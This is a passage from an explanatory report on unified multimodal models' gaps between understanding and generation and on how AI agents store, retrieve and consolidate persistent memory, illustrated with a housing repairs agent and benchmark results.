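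The benchmark includes 500 questions on spatial reasoning, such as how a camera moved between two pictures or how large an object is. The best system, Google's Gemini Pro with the image generator Nano Banana Pro, scored only 38.4%. GPT-4o scored 36.0% on its own and 27.0% with an image tool. BAGEL scored 28.4% against its baseline's 25.4%, but with 500 questions, chance alone can move either score by about two points in either direction. Most of the unified models date from late 2024 to early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

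Nearly all of these experiments are about text and pictures. The closest evidence on sound and vision together comes from Harwath and colleagues, who found that mixing the two early made Gemma 4 12B no more accurate. This does not show whether training on sound improved the model's vision.

### The same question in words and in pictures

If understanding and generation shared knowledge, a model that can name who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* should also be able to draw him. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in either text or images for *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*. GPT-5-mini marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample of 200.

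*Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Each model answered 2,164 text questions from existing benchmarks, on subjects including science, mathematics and programming, once in text and once as a picture of the written answer.

In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (October 2026), Li, Hong and colleagues tested whether a model could answer text questions using facts it had learned from pictures. They invented 350 facts and put them only in the training images. For example, one prompt asked for "Arvenbrock's jersey", and the picture showed the number 10, which the prompt didn't mention. After training, they asked the model in text what number was on the jersey.

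All three groups tested BAGEL:

| Task for BAGEL | Score in text (%) | Score as a picture (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Editing instructions | 59.2 | 75.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| Counting objects and swapping the numbers | 17.0 | 8.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| Reasoning | 35.7 | 5.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| Benchmark questions, with the answer written out | 77.0 | 0.2 | Jiang and colleagues |
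| Invented facts seen only in pictures | 8.9 | 31.4 | Li and colleagues |

Models usually do better with text than with images, except on editing and on facts they learned by drawing. Jiang's result is the most extreme and the hardest to interpret. As a control, Jiang and colleagues gave each model the correct answer and asked it only to write that answer in a picture. BAGEL scored 11.3% for correctness, and no other unified model reached 4%. They argue that poor drawing is not the cause of the failure, because scores on the control barely correlate with scores on the main task, but a weak correlation is expected when nearly all the scores are close to zero. Qwen-Image, which they tested only as an image generator, is better evidence for their view because it scored 48.4% when it was given the answer and 6.5% when it had to work the answer out.

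The October results are also weaker than they first appear, because random guessing would score 16.0% on the text questions. BAGEL and GLM-Omni scored below that, and SenseNova-U1 reached 20.0%, mostly because of one 50-question category with only two possible answers. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but gave none of them in text. So drawing practice taught these models new facts, but they couldn't give most of them when asked in text.

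### Why a model can describe something it cannot draw

Part of the explanation is that a model answering in text can write out its working, which becomes part of its context, whereas a model that draws straight away has only the request to work from. A request for "the same number of erasers as 3 − 2" contains a 3 and a 2 but no 1. Niu and colleagues found that BAGEL drew the right number of objects for 7% of one-step arithmetic problems, and for 60% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Across all their arithmetic and rule-following tasks, its average rose from 2.8% to 50.8%. The other open models they tested averaged 5% or less without written reasoning.

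Knowledge can also be tied to how the model learned it. Niu and colleagues taught models about fictional characters through text, then asked for pictures of things such as a character's favourite fruit. One model, BAGEL, succeeded 10% of the time, or 63% with written reasoning. When the researchers instead described the attributes and asked for the character, BAGEL succeeded only 15% of the time, even with written reasoning. Wang and colleagues edited about 100 associations, such as replacing a microwave oven with a rice cooker. Training either the text side or the drawing side had little effect on the other's output.

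Drawing also requires more detail than writing. "A brown stain to the left of the light" fits many photographs, but a model drawing the scene has to choose the stain's size, the layout of the tiles and the shape of the light, and can get each wrong. In one of the editing experiments by Wang and colleagues, accuracy in text levelled off at around 80% within a few thousand training steps, while drawing took far longer to approach that level.

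### Using one output to check the other

An officer might ask the repairs agent to describe the leak in words and then mark it on the tenant's photograph, treating agreement between the two as confirmation. The value of this check depends on how closely a model's errors in the two media are linked, which can be calculated from Wang and colleagues' scores. On world-knowledge questions, BAGEL drew the correct answer for 59% of those it answered correctly in words and 53% of those it got wrong in words, although it got few wrong. Whether the written answer was correct therefore predicted almost nothing about the drawing. When the two disagreed, the drawing was wrong about 85% of the time, so an officer who investigated every mismatch would mostly find that the written diagnosis was right and the marked photograph was wrong.

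Better models may be more consistent. On reasoning questions, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 drew the correct answer to 70% of the questions it had answered correctly in words and 19% of those it had answered incorrectly. But it is a closed product and may use different models for text and images. The table these figures come from also has an impossible entry for another model, UniPic2, which is listed as getting more reasoning questions right in both words and pictures than in pictures overall, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. *Unison* (2026) measures four things in unified models, including internal consistency, and reports critical gaps.

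When the agent reasons in writing before it draws, its description and drawing agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. If the agent writes "leak behind the bath" and then draws from that sentence, the picture will match whether or not the sentence is true. Both outputs also depend on the same reading of the photograph, so if the model mistakes a shadow for damp, both can repeat the error. A moisture meter would be a better check, as would a second model with different training that is given the photograph but not the first model's answer.

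### Limits of design and limits of training

The clearest evidence that the limit comes from design is an experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which changing the route that pictures took reversed which skill suffered. Han and colleagues similarly conclude from their own models that sharing the attention layers helps the skills support each other, while separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually, reduce competition.

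Training can reduce other failures without changing the model's design. Niu and colleagues had BAGEL write out its reasoning, draw the result and discard the pictures it marked as wrong. They then trained it on the remaining requests and pictures, without the reasoning. Its score on one-step sums, answered without written reasoning, rose from 7% to 29%. On chains of invented rules, BAGEL learned almost nothing when training started with the hard examples, and tended to draw the same one of two possible objects every time. When training moved from easy examples to hard ones, it reached 27% on the hardest level.

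Li and colleagues also trained the models to draw a picture, read it and then answer, using half of the invented subjects. On the other half, SenseNova-U1 named 84% of badge shapes correctly in text, where guessing would give 20%, but it still scored zero on jersey numbers. Removing the part of the loss that rewarded correct pictures in those training examples reduced GLM-Omni's average accuracy from 26.9% to 13.7%, so the drawing itself helped.

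The losses in *UniG2U-Bench* are harder to attribute to a cause. Wen and colleagues blame interference between the two objectives, and reject forgetting as an explanation because developers kept training these models on understanding data. But that data may have been worse than the original model's training data, which would lower scores whatever the model's design. Wen and colleagues also found that unified models built from the same starting model had similar patterns of gains and losses, while models that shared only a method of generating images were much less alike.

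## How does a system remember after a conversation ends?

The repairs agent could connect October's stain with June's plumbing job because software outside the model had saved a record of the job. The harness copied that record into the context window along with the tenant's new message. Most persistent memory in current products works this way. The hard part is deciding what to save and what to retrieve.

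### The working context and its cache

During a conversation, the model works only from what is in the context window. In each layer it computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then adds up their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. The earlier keys and values stay the same as the conversation grows, so the software computes them once and keeps them in the chip's fast memory, in the attention cache (also called the key-value or KV cache). Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token of its answer.

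The size of the cache is a simple product:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, the head dimension is the length of its vectors, and "bytes" is the storage for each number. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for a single token. The cache would take about 50 GB for the ten-minute silent video from earlier, which is 153,600 tokens, and about 328 GB for a million tokens. If the model has 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, its weights take 140 GB. Each concurrent conversation needs its own cache.

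These figures are already lower because the model, like many others, lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 64 separate sets instead of 8, it would need 2.6 MB per token.

A provider can save a cache for a while to make a follow-up question cheaper, but the cache is a poor long-term record because it works only with the exact model that produced it, and changing one word invalidates everything computed after that word. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes it as short-term memory, which keeps nearly full detail but needs more storage with each token. At roughly four characters a token, a million tokens of English take about 4 MB as plain text, some 80,000 times less than the cache.

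A larger context window postpones the problem. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* reports that Gemini 3 has a window of a million tokens, but that one user's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Even when everything fits, filling the window can make recall less reliable, because models tend to recall material in the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end.

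### Compaction and what it loses

When a long task approaches the limit of the context window, the harness can compact the conversation history. It has the model summarise the history so far, then opens a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and usually the last few messages. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) lists some alternatives: keeping only the most recent turns, writing summaries at several levels of detail, or preserving the full text only of passages relevant to the current request.

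The model writes a summary before anyone knows what the agent will need later, so it may leave out details that turn out to matter. Suppose the tenant mentions in her first message that she works nights and must not get calls before noon. After an hour of diagnosis, the summary reads "brown stain, flat 12, suspected pipe leak, specialist wanted this week". This is accurate but omits the restriction on calls, so the agent rings her at nine in the morning. Nothing in the new context shows that anything is missing, so the agent has no reason to go back and check.

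Repeated compaction makes this worse, which Du calls summarisation drift. In Du's hypothetical example, an agent handles 50 exchanges a day, and a week of them passes through at least three summaries. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly is likely to have been lost by then. If a detail has an 80% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 50% chance of surviving three and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Du proposes keeping the raw records in a store outside the context, so that the agent can look up what the summary left out.

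Compaction is also limited to a single conversation with a single agent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), so it cannot connect a job in June with a complaint in October.

### The loop of writing, managing and reading

A memory store is a set of files, a database or a graph that the harness keeps outside the model. Du describes its use with two equations:

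aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Mₜ is the store at step t and xₜ is the new input. The reading function R selects the entries relevant to the input. The model π takes the input, those entries and the current goals gₜ, and produces an action aₜ. The updating function U revises the store based on the action, its result oₜ and any score rₜ for how well it went. In October, the input is "it has come back", R returns the entry for the June job, and the action is to book a leak specialist. U might then write: "Resealing the bath upstairs did not cure the stain. Specialist booked."

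The two equations feed each other. What the agent reads affects what it does, and what it does becomes the next entry, so one bad entry can mislead it for months. (An attacker can plant such entries on purpose, which is memory poisoning.)

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this life cycle to distinguish memory from long context windows and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A long context window lets the model process more at once. RAG finds passages in a collection and adds them to the prompt. Memory also needs rules for what to store, when to revise it and how to delete it. By that standard, a search box over all of a tenant's old messages is retrieval without memory management.

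The simplest thing a system can store is the full transcript. This loses nothing, but it grows with every message and mixes tenants' guesses with plumbers' findings. Extracted facts are shorter and easier to search, but as with a summary, the system has to choose what to keep before it knows what will be asked later. It can also store a lesson from an earlier attempt, such as "check the flat above before sealing anything". *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this reflection, and distinguishes versions in which the model criticises its own record from versions that rely on outside evidence, which are less exposed to the model's own errors.

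The size of an entry also matters. Du notes that entries of one sentence or one tool call can split up a chain of reasoning, while entries that hold whole sessions make the useful line hard to find. Each entry also needs a date and a source. The note from the first section, "damp, bathroom, flat 12", would do less harm if it read "tenant's photo, 3 October, possible damp, no inspection yet".

If the store contains two phone numbers for the same tenant, the system can overwrite the old one, keep both with dates, or mark the old one as superseded. Always using the latest entry works for phone numbers but not for diagnoses, because a tenant's guess in October should not replace a plumber's inspection in September. Expiry rules have the same weakness, since a rule that deletes old delivery times after a year would also delete the asbestos survey.

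Luo and colleagues explain that stale entries are hard to catch because an outdated fact is still about the right subject, so a search returns it with no sign that anything is wrong. They also cite research in which letting the memory store grow without limit made agents perform worse, because errors spread from old entries into new work.

### How the system finds an entry

Most stores search by vector similarity. An embedding model turns each entry into a vector, and turns the request into another one, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine:

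similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

For a request q = (0.8, 0.6), an entry at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and one at (0.6, −0.8) scores zero. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. This method can match "damp patch" with "brown stain" although they share no words, and Du says it scales to millions of records. But it is poor at capturing relations. The record that matters in October concerns a bath in the flat above and may not mention flat 12, a ceiling or a stain, so its vector could be far from that of the tenant's message.

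A graph store would find the repair by following recorded links from flat 12 to the flat above it, and from that flat to the bath resealed there in June. An ordinary database can list every leak in a block since June, which similarity search cannot do reliably. But someone has to decide in advance which relations to record, and software has to extract them correctly from untidy messages.

File search is the simplest method. The store is a folder of text files, and the agent uses ordinary tool calls to list them, search for keywords and open the ones it selects. An officer can read the same files. The method relies on sensible file names and good search terms, and the agent wastes steps when it chooses poor terms.

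The request is often a bad search query. "Why has it come back?" contains almost nothing to match on. A system can have the model rewrite it first, for example as "previous leaks and plumbing work in or above flat 12", or run several searches and merge the results. Many products combine methods. Microsoft Research's *Memora* keeps detailed content in one layer and indexes it in a lighter one, so that the agent can search short descriptions without losing the full record.

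### Two designs from 2023

Later systems borrow heavily from Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters run by a language model. Each character had a growing stream of observations, and the software had to choose a few for the prompt. It gave each one a score with three parts:

score = w₁ · recency + w₂ · importance + w₃ · relevance

Recency decays with the time since the system last retrieved the entry. The language model rates importance when the entry is new, and relevance is the entry's vector similarity to the current situation. The software scales all three scores to between 0 and 1.

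In the repairs agent example, recency falls by 1% a day and every weight is 1. The importance and relevance figures below are invented.

| Entry | Days since last use | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath above flat 12 resealed | 120 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.60 |
| Tenant has asthma, treat damp as urgent | 240 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.49 |
| Tenant asked about bin collection | 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.19 |

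If there is room for two entries, the agent gets those about the bath and the asthma, which is the right choice. Doubling the weight on recency raises the bins to 2.18, ahead of the bath at 1.90 and the asthma at 1.58. The ranking depends on weights that somebody has to pick, and weights that suit a simulated town may not suit repairs. Also, because recency is counted from the last retrieval, an entry that the agent keeps using stays near the top whether or not it is true.

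MemGPT, also from 2023, took its design from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. The context window serves as the fast memory. Outside it, MemGPT has a searchable database of past messages and an archive with a vector index. When the context fills up, the system moves older messages to the database, and the model can retrieve them with a tool call. Other tools let the model search the archive or save a fact to a section that always stays in the context.

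When a model can search past messages, the originals remain available, whereas compaction alone leaves only a summary. But the model has to decide to search. If the context contains no hint that the tenant works nights, it may never look up her working hours. With ChatGPT's "bio" tool, the model only had to write the memories, not decide when to retrieve them.

### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

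Researchers often sort memory entries into three types taken from psychology. Episodic memory records particular events, such as a plumber resealing the bath above flat 12 one day in June. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as "the 1970s blocks have steel pipes". Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as the steps for booking a leak specialist when a tenant has no fixed working hours. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stored its procedures as working code so it could reuse a routine without writing it again.

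A system can turn memories of specific events into a general fact. In Du's illustration, a user corrects a date format on three occasions, and the system replaces the three episodes with the fact that the user prefers day-month-year. The general fact takes up less space and is easier to apply, but it may be wrong. Three leaks in one block, for example, could mean bad pipes or a single tenant who leaves the bath running. Du considers this step fragile in current systems, which depend on developers' rules or on periodic summaries by a model. An officer can at least check the general fact if it keeps links to the episodes behind it.

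Han and colleagues use the psychological terms only as a vocabulary and warn against reading too much into them. They do not claim that these systems remember as people do. All three kinds of memory may be stored in the same database with different labels.

### Learning when to save and when to discard

In the designs above, a developer writes the memory rules or the model is told in a prompt to use its judgement. A newer approach uses reinforcement learning to train the model to manage the memory store. Software rewards successful attempts and adjusts the model's weights to make the choices made in those attempts more likely.

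Du describes a 2026 system, Agentic Memory, that gives the model five tools: store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard. It is trained with a form of group relative policy optimisation, which runs several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt counts as +0.75 and each of the others as −0.25, before scaling. Training then makes everything the model did in the successful attempt more probable, including its decisions to store or discard information.

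Training a model to manage its memory is difficult because a note saved in June may prove useful only in October, after hundreds of other choices, and the training method has to identify which of them helped. According to Du, models trained this way have found strategies that nobody programmed, such as summarising before the context is full, but the training is expensive. A model trained on tasks that last a few hours may also learn to discard information that matters after four months, because it gets no reward for keeping it.

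### Memory in the weights

A system can also store information in a network's weights, which is called parametric memory. A developer might fine-tune the model on new facts, edit particular weights, or add an adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each customer. Developers normally make these changes between conversations.

Titans, published in 2025, updates weights while the model is in use. Alongside attention it has a small network M that learns to return the right value v when given a key k. The loss is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖², and after each piece of input the system takes a training step. Leaving out a term that carries over part of earlier updates, the step is:

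M ← (1 − α) · M − θ · ∇ℓ

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, θ sets the size of the step, and α sets how quickly old content fades. For example, if a memory has a single weight of 0.2, and the correct value for a key of 1 is 1, the loss is 0.64 and the gradient is −1.6. With θ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the weight becomes 0.19 + 0.16 = 0.35, which is closer to the correct value. If the weight had been 0.9, the gradient would have been only −0.2. Unexpected input therefore changes the memory more than familiar input does.

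Several successors vary the method. TTT-E2E (2025) trains the updating process end to end, Nested Learning (2025) updates different parts of the network at different speeds, and In-Place TTT (2026) changes weights in the model's existing feed-forward layers. Zhoubian and colleagues list the risks of the whole group as drift, instability, and a mismatch between the loss the system minimises and what the user needs. Because of that mismatch, the bathroom with unusual tiles may produce a larger update than the ordinary-looking sentence about asthma.

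Zhoubian and colleagues use "long-term" for any memory that influences computation over a long span, including the fixed-size state into which some models compress a very long input. That state can still disappear when the session ends. To keep it, a provider would have to save separate weights for each customer. Assuming 100 million weights of 2 bytes each, that is 200 MB per customer, or 2 TB for 10,000 customers. An officer could not find a detail such as "asthma" by reading those files, because they contain only numbers.

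### Consolidation between sessions

An agent that writes notes as it works sees only the current job, so it doesn't compare its new notes with those from earlier sessions. Over many sessions, duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries build up. Consolidation is a separate pass that reviews past sessions and merges, corrects or deletes stored memories.

Anthropic launched a version of this, called "dreaming", on 6 May 2026 for developers who run agents on its Managed Agents platform. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the job takes one existing memory store and between 1 and 100 session transcripts. A Claude model reads them, merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns that appear only across sessions. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. The developer can inspect the new store, then attach it to future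 sessions or discard it. A run takes minutes to a few hours.

For the repairs service, a dream might replace nine complaints with the entry "stains in this block usually come from the shared riser". Whether that entry is right depends on the transcripts, and the "latest value" rule would let a tenant's guess replace an inspection result. The developer can give general instructions, such as "preserve inspection results", but Anthropic warns that instructions to change a specific line usually have no effect.

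Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that can update memory automatically or hold changes for review. In the documentation, however, a developer starts the job through the programming interface, and the new memory store is always separate. Fully automatic updates therefore need extra software to start the job and attach the new store. The announcement also reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by the legal AI company Harvey. It omits the starting rate, which must have been about 17% or less for a sixfold rise to be possible, so the agents had previously failed at most of those tasks.

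Cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. One hundred transcripts of 20,000 tokens each total 2 million tokens, which would cost about two dollars to read once at the price assumed earlier of one dollar per million, excluding output. Keeping the transcripts may be the larger commitment, because a system can't review sessions it has deleted. Anthropic excludes dreaming from its zero-data-retention arrangement unless the customer hosts the agents itself.

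OpenAI's *Dreaming* uses the same word for ChatGPT's background review of past chats, which began in April 2025. It also announces a rebuilt version, which iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) dates to 4 June 2026. The new version revises entries as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026, and ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants in the wrong country. OpenAI says it cut the computation needed to serve free users about fivefold. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that factual recall in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%. ChatGPT users can see and correct a summary afterwards, but unlike Anthropic's developers, they do not get a separate draft to approve.

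### How the designs compare

| Design | Capacity | Main cost | Inspection | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention cache | The context window | Fast memory, 0.33 MB a token in the example above | Only through the original text | Simple: the provider clears the cache |
| Compacted summary | A long history in a few thousand tokens | Lost detail, and a model run for each summary | Easy to read, but omissions do not show | Edit the summary, and the full record if one exists |
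| Text files or vector store | Up to millions of entries | Searching, and tokens for each entry returned | Easy, one entry at a time | Easy for an entry, harder for its copies |
| Graph or database | Large | Choosing relations and extracting them correctly | Easy, including the links | Easy for a record, harder for conclusions drawn from it |
| Weights updated in use | Fixed by the number of weights | Training steps during use, and separate weights for each customer | Very hard | Very hard without a reset or retraining |

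Han and colleagues give the same ranking on governance, with external stores strongest for tracing and deleting information and parametric memory weakest. This is a strong argument for an external store if a housing association has to answer a tenant's complaint or a legal request to erase her data, even if another design recalls more.

Even when an entry is easy to delete, copies may remain elsewhere. If the tenant asks the association to forget her asthma, the information may be in the old store, the consolidated store, the session transcripts and a general note about vulnerable tenants. Anthropic does not change the input store, which protects against a bad consolidation but leaves one more copy to find.

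### What current assistants store

The three best-known consumer assistants all keep readable records but differ in how much of those records a user can see. The table is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's help page on personalisation in Gemini.

| Assistant | What it can draw on | What the user can see or change | What can remain after a deletion |
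|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail | A summary, individual saved memories, and sources under some answers | A saved memory outlives its chat; OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days |
| Claude | Topics saved during chats, and a search of past chats on paid plans | Every saved topic, to read, edit or delete | A saved topic outlives the chat it came from |
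| Gemini | Past chats, the user's instructions, and connected Google apps such as Gmail and Photos | Which apps to connect and which chats to keep, with a switch for a single chat | Information remains available until the user both deletes the chats and disconnects the app |

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, and that the sources under an answer may not show everything that influenced it. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but leaves the original chat, file or email in place. To remove a fact completely, the user has to find it in the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps.

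Claude's list of topics is easier to check. By default, Claude does not save health, religion, politics and similar subjects, and it never saves some things, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even on request. A tenant's asthma would stay out of Claude's memory unless she opted in, whereas OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if a user shares it. These settings are for the companies' own apps, so an association that builds its repairs agent on a developer platform should not assume they apply and may have to write an equivalent rule itself.

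9to5Google reported in March 2026 that Google had extended Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's other Google data, to free accounts and renamed its past-chats setting "Memory". Users opt in to the connected apps, but the past-chats setting was on by default when Google brought it to all users in Canada, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

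Smaller and newer products offer similar controls. Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?* explains that users of its assistant, Vibe, can view, add, edit and delete memories. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that keeps each person's data on a dedicated virtual machine and accepts instructions to "forget" specific things. Meta does not explain whether forgetting a fact also removes the conversation where it came up. Later in 2026, Meta plans to offer a version for which only the user holds the encryption key.

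The design of a memory system can affect whether deleting a chat also deletes what the system remembered from it. Claude's older memory was a single summary rebuilt daily from the user's chats, so information from a deleted chat disappeared from it within 24 hours. The newer version saves topics as the user types, which makes a correction available in the next conversation, but it stores them separately from the chat, so they remain after the chat is deleted. The controls for organisations have also changed. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that if an administrator switched memory off, everyone's entries would be permanently deleted. According to its later instructions, the entries remain, but employees can't see or delete them while memory is off, and Claude can use them again if an administrator switches it back on.

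## Does memory make agents more accurate and better at long-range planning?

Persistent memory lets an agent find facts in a long history with a small fraction of the computation needed to reread it, often with little loss of accuracy. There is much less evidence that it improves the agent's later work. Memory helps with some tasks, such as long searches and familiar routines, but makes no difference or lowers the success rate on others.

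Most published scores measure only recall. The repairs agent must recall June's plumbing job, draw the right conclusion from it and use that to get a better repair. An agent that retrieves the June record but books the same plumber again would pass a recall test without getting the leak fixed.

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory methods using the same models and prompts. With the open model Qwen3-32B, a graph store was best at answering questions about long conversations, scoring 0.68 out of 1. With the same kind of store, the model completed 31 of 134 simulated household tasks, compared with 30 without memory, and 24 of 148 programming tasks, compared with 26 without. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance, so the graph store had no measurable effect on how many tasks the model completed.

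### Tests of recall

The LoCoMo test, from 2024, has 1,986 questions about ten computer-generated conversations, each spread over as many as 35 sessions. Some questions require one fact, and others require combining several. The rest are about dates, draw on general knowledge, or have no answer in the conversation. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) reports that giving a model a whole conversation took only about 23,000 tokens. That is a small part of a current context window, so a model can now take the test without a memory system.

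*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes current memory systems as close to saturating LoCoMo. Whether they are close depends on the model and on how answers are scored. Huang and colleagues got a best score of 0.72 from three small open models, with another language model as judge. Terranova and colleagues instead counted the words that an answer shared with the reference answer, and GPT-4o mini scored only 32 out of 100 on single-fact questions when given the whole conversation. LoCoMo scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

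LongMemEval, also a 2024 benchmark, has 500 questions that test finding facts, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated information, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. It is harder to do well on this benchmark by giving the model the full history. On the version Huang and colleagues used, Qwen3-32B scored 0.19 with the full history and 0.63 with the graph store.

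MemoryAgentBench tests four abilities separately: finding a fact, understanding a long text as a whole, learning a task from examples in the history, and resolving conflicts between old and new facts. All three models that Huang and colleagues tested did worst at resolving conflicts, with best scores of 0.32, 0.44 and 0.55. When the history grew from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, the full-history method's score rose from 0.27 to 0.48, because the history no longer fitted and the software cut the oldest entries, which held the outdated facts. In the repairs service, the same cut would have removed the June job.

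Many of these scores come from a language model acting as judge. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) checked one such judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, against people who compared pairs of answers about scientific papers. When Gemini's two scores differed by less than two points on a ten-point scale, it agreed with people's choices in 11 of 22 cases, no better than chance. When the gap was larger, it agreed in 38 of 39. A judge like this can distinguish a good system from a bad one but can't rank the top few.

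### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

MemoryArena tests whether memory improves later work. Each of its 701 tasks has 2 to 16 sessions, and the later sessions depend on information from earlier ones. In one shopping task, the agent buys a television and a compact soundbar, then needs a wall mount. Under the task's instructions, compact soundbars go with articulating mounts, not low-profile ones. An agent using keyword search retrieved the compatibility rules but not its record of the soundbar, and bought a low-profile mount.

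The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with five kinds of memory, according to He and colleagues. Mem0 extracts short facts from past sessions, and Letta is the current version of MemGPT.

| Memory | Shopping | Group travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Keyword search | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
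| Vector search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |

Simple vector search had the highest average, and both dedicated memory systems did worse than using the full history. Sheverev and colleagues cite MemoryArena for the claim that systems with near-perfect recall drop to 40–60% when they have to use what they remember, but the benchmark's own averages are far lower than that.

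Memory helped most in web search. Each session adds a condition, and the final answer has to meet all of them. A single session's record can exceed 120,000 tokens, so the full history soon becomes too long to use well. Web search is also MemoryArena's closest test of whether an agent can revise a plan, because a new condition can rule out an earlier candidate. Group travel tests this less, although it looks more like planning, because the first traveller's itinerary is fixed and the agent only adds other people's plans to it. The travel agent never has to abandon a failed plan, whereas the repairs agent did when the stain returned.

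Missing information explains only some of the failures. Researchers gave the agent the correct results of earlier sessions and short summaries of how to do the work. The success rate rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, from 6% to 11% in web search and from 0% to 5% in group travel. Even with nearly ideal memory, the agent failed most of the tasks. Some mistakes had nothing to do with memory. When asked for the cheapest suitable face cream, for example, GPT-5-mini bought the first one it opened without checking the other prices.

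A more recent study, *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026), used GPT-5.4-mini with a system the researchers designed themselves. The system completed 108 of the 701 tasks (15.4%), including 13 of the 270 group trips. Mem0 completed 43 tasks in the same experiment. The averages in the table give each subject equal weight, so they are not comparable with the 15.4% figure.

The new system uses a separate program to decide when to supply a memory, so the agent doesn't have to start a search itself. In one version, each memory is stored with a condition, and the program supplies the memory when the agent is about to take an action that meets it. The repairs agent could have a rule that supplies the tenant's working hours before any phone call, which would prevent the nine o'clock call to a tenant who works nights.

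Zhuang and colleagues also tested this version on 173 tasks in simulated personal applications such as email. With Mem0, the share of checks the agent passed fell from 35.8% early in a task to 23.6% late in it. With the new system, it fell by less than one percentage point. Making Mem0 search at the same moments as the new system raised its overall score from 29.5% to 35.3%, but took 82% longer. This is good evidence that the timing of searches matters, but they did not run the agents without memory, so the results do not show how much memory contributed.

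### Routines and one-off problems

Memory helps more when an agent does similar tasks many times. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) tests a much stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, without memory and with each of ten memory methods. Without memory, the model completed 69% of the simulated household tasks and 68% of a set of formal planning problems. All ten methods improved both figures. The best, MemCon, raised them to 91% and 88%, while Voyager's method of storing procedures raised them to 89% and 84%.

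The same methods helped little on GAIA, a set of varied questions that require research and tools. The model answered 32.1% correctly without memory, and eight of the ten methods lowered that score. Most of the drops were only a few questions out of 165, but the method based on Generative Agents had a drop of eight. This is probably because household tasks repeat, so a routine that worked once works again, while research questions have little in common. On this evidence, a repairs agent should gain more from remembering how to book a leak specialist than from remembering how it solved an unusual fault.

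### Comparisons at equal cost

A system that puts more text in front of the model has an advantage that may have nothing to do with how it stores memories. Terranova and colleagues reported the cost of each method, though they did not equalise it. These are their results for GPT-4o mini on LoCoMo, scored out of 100:

| Method | Tokens per question | One fact | Several facts | Dates | General knowledge | No answer exists |
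|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 23,132 | 31.8 | 19.9 | 12.2 | 55.9 | 52.9 |
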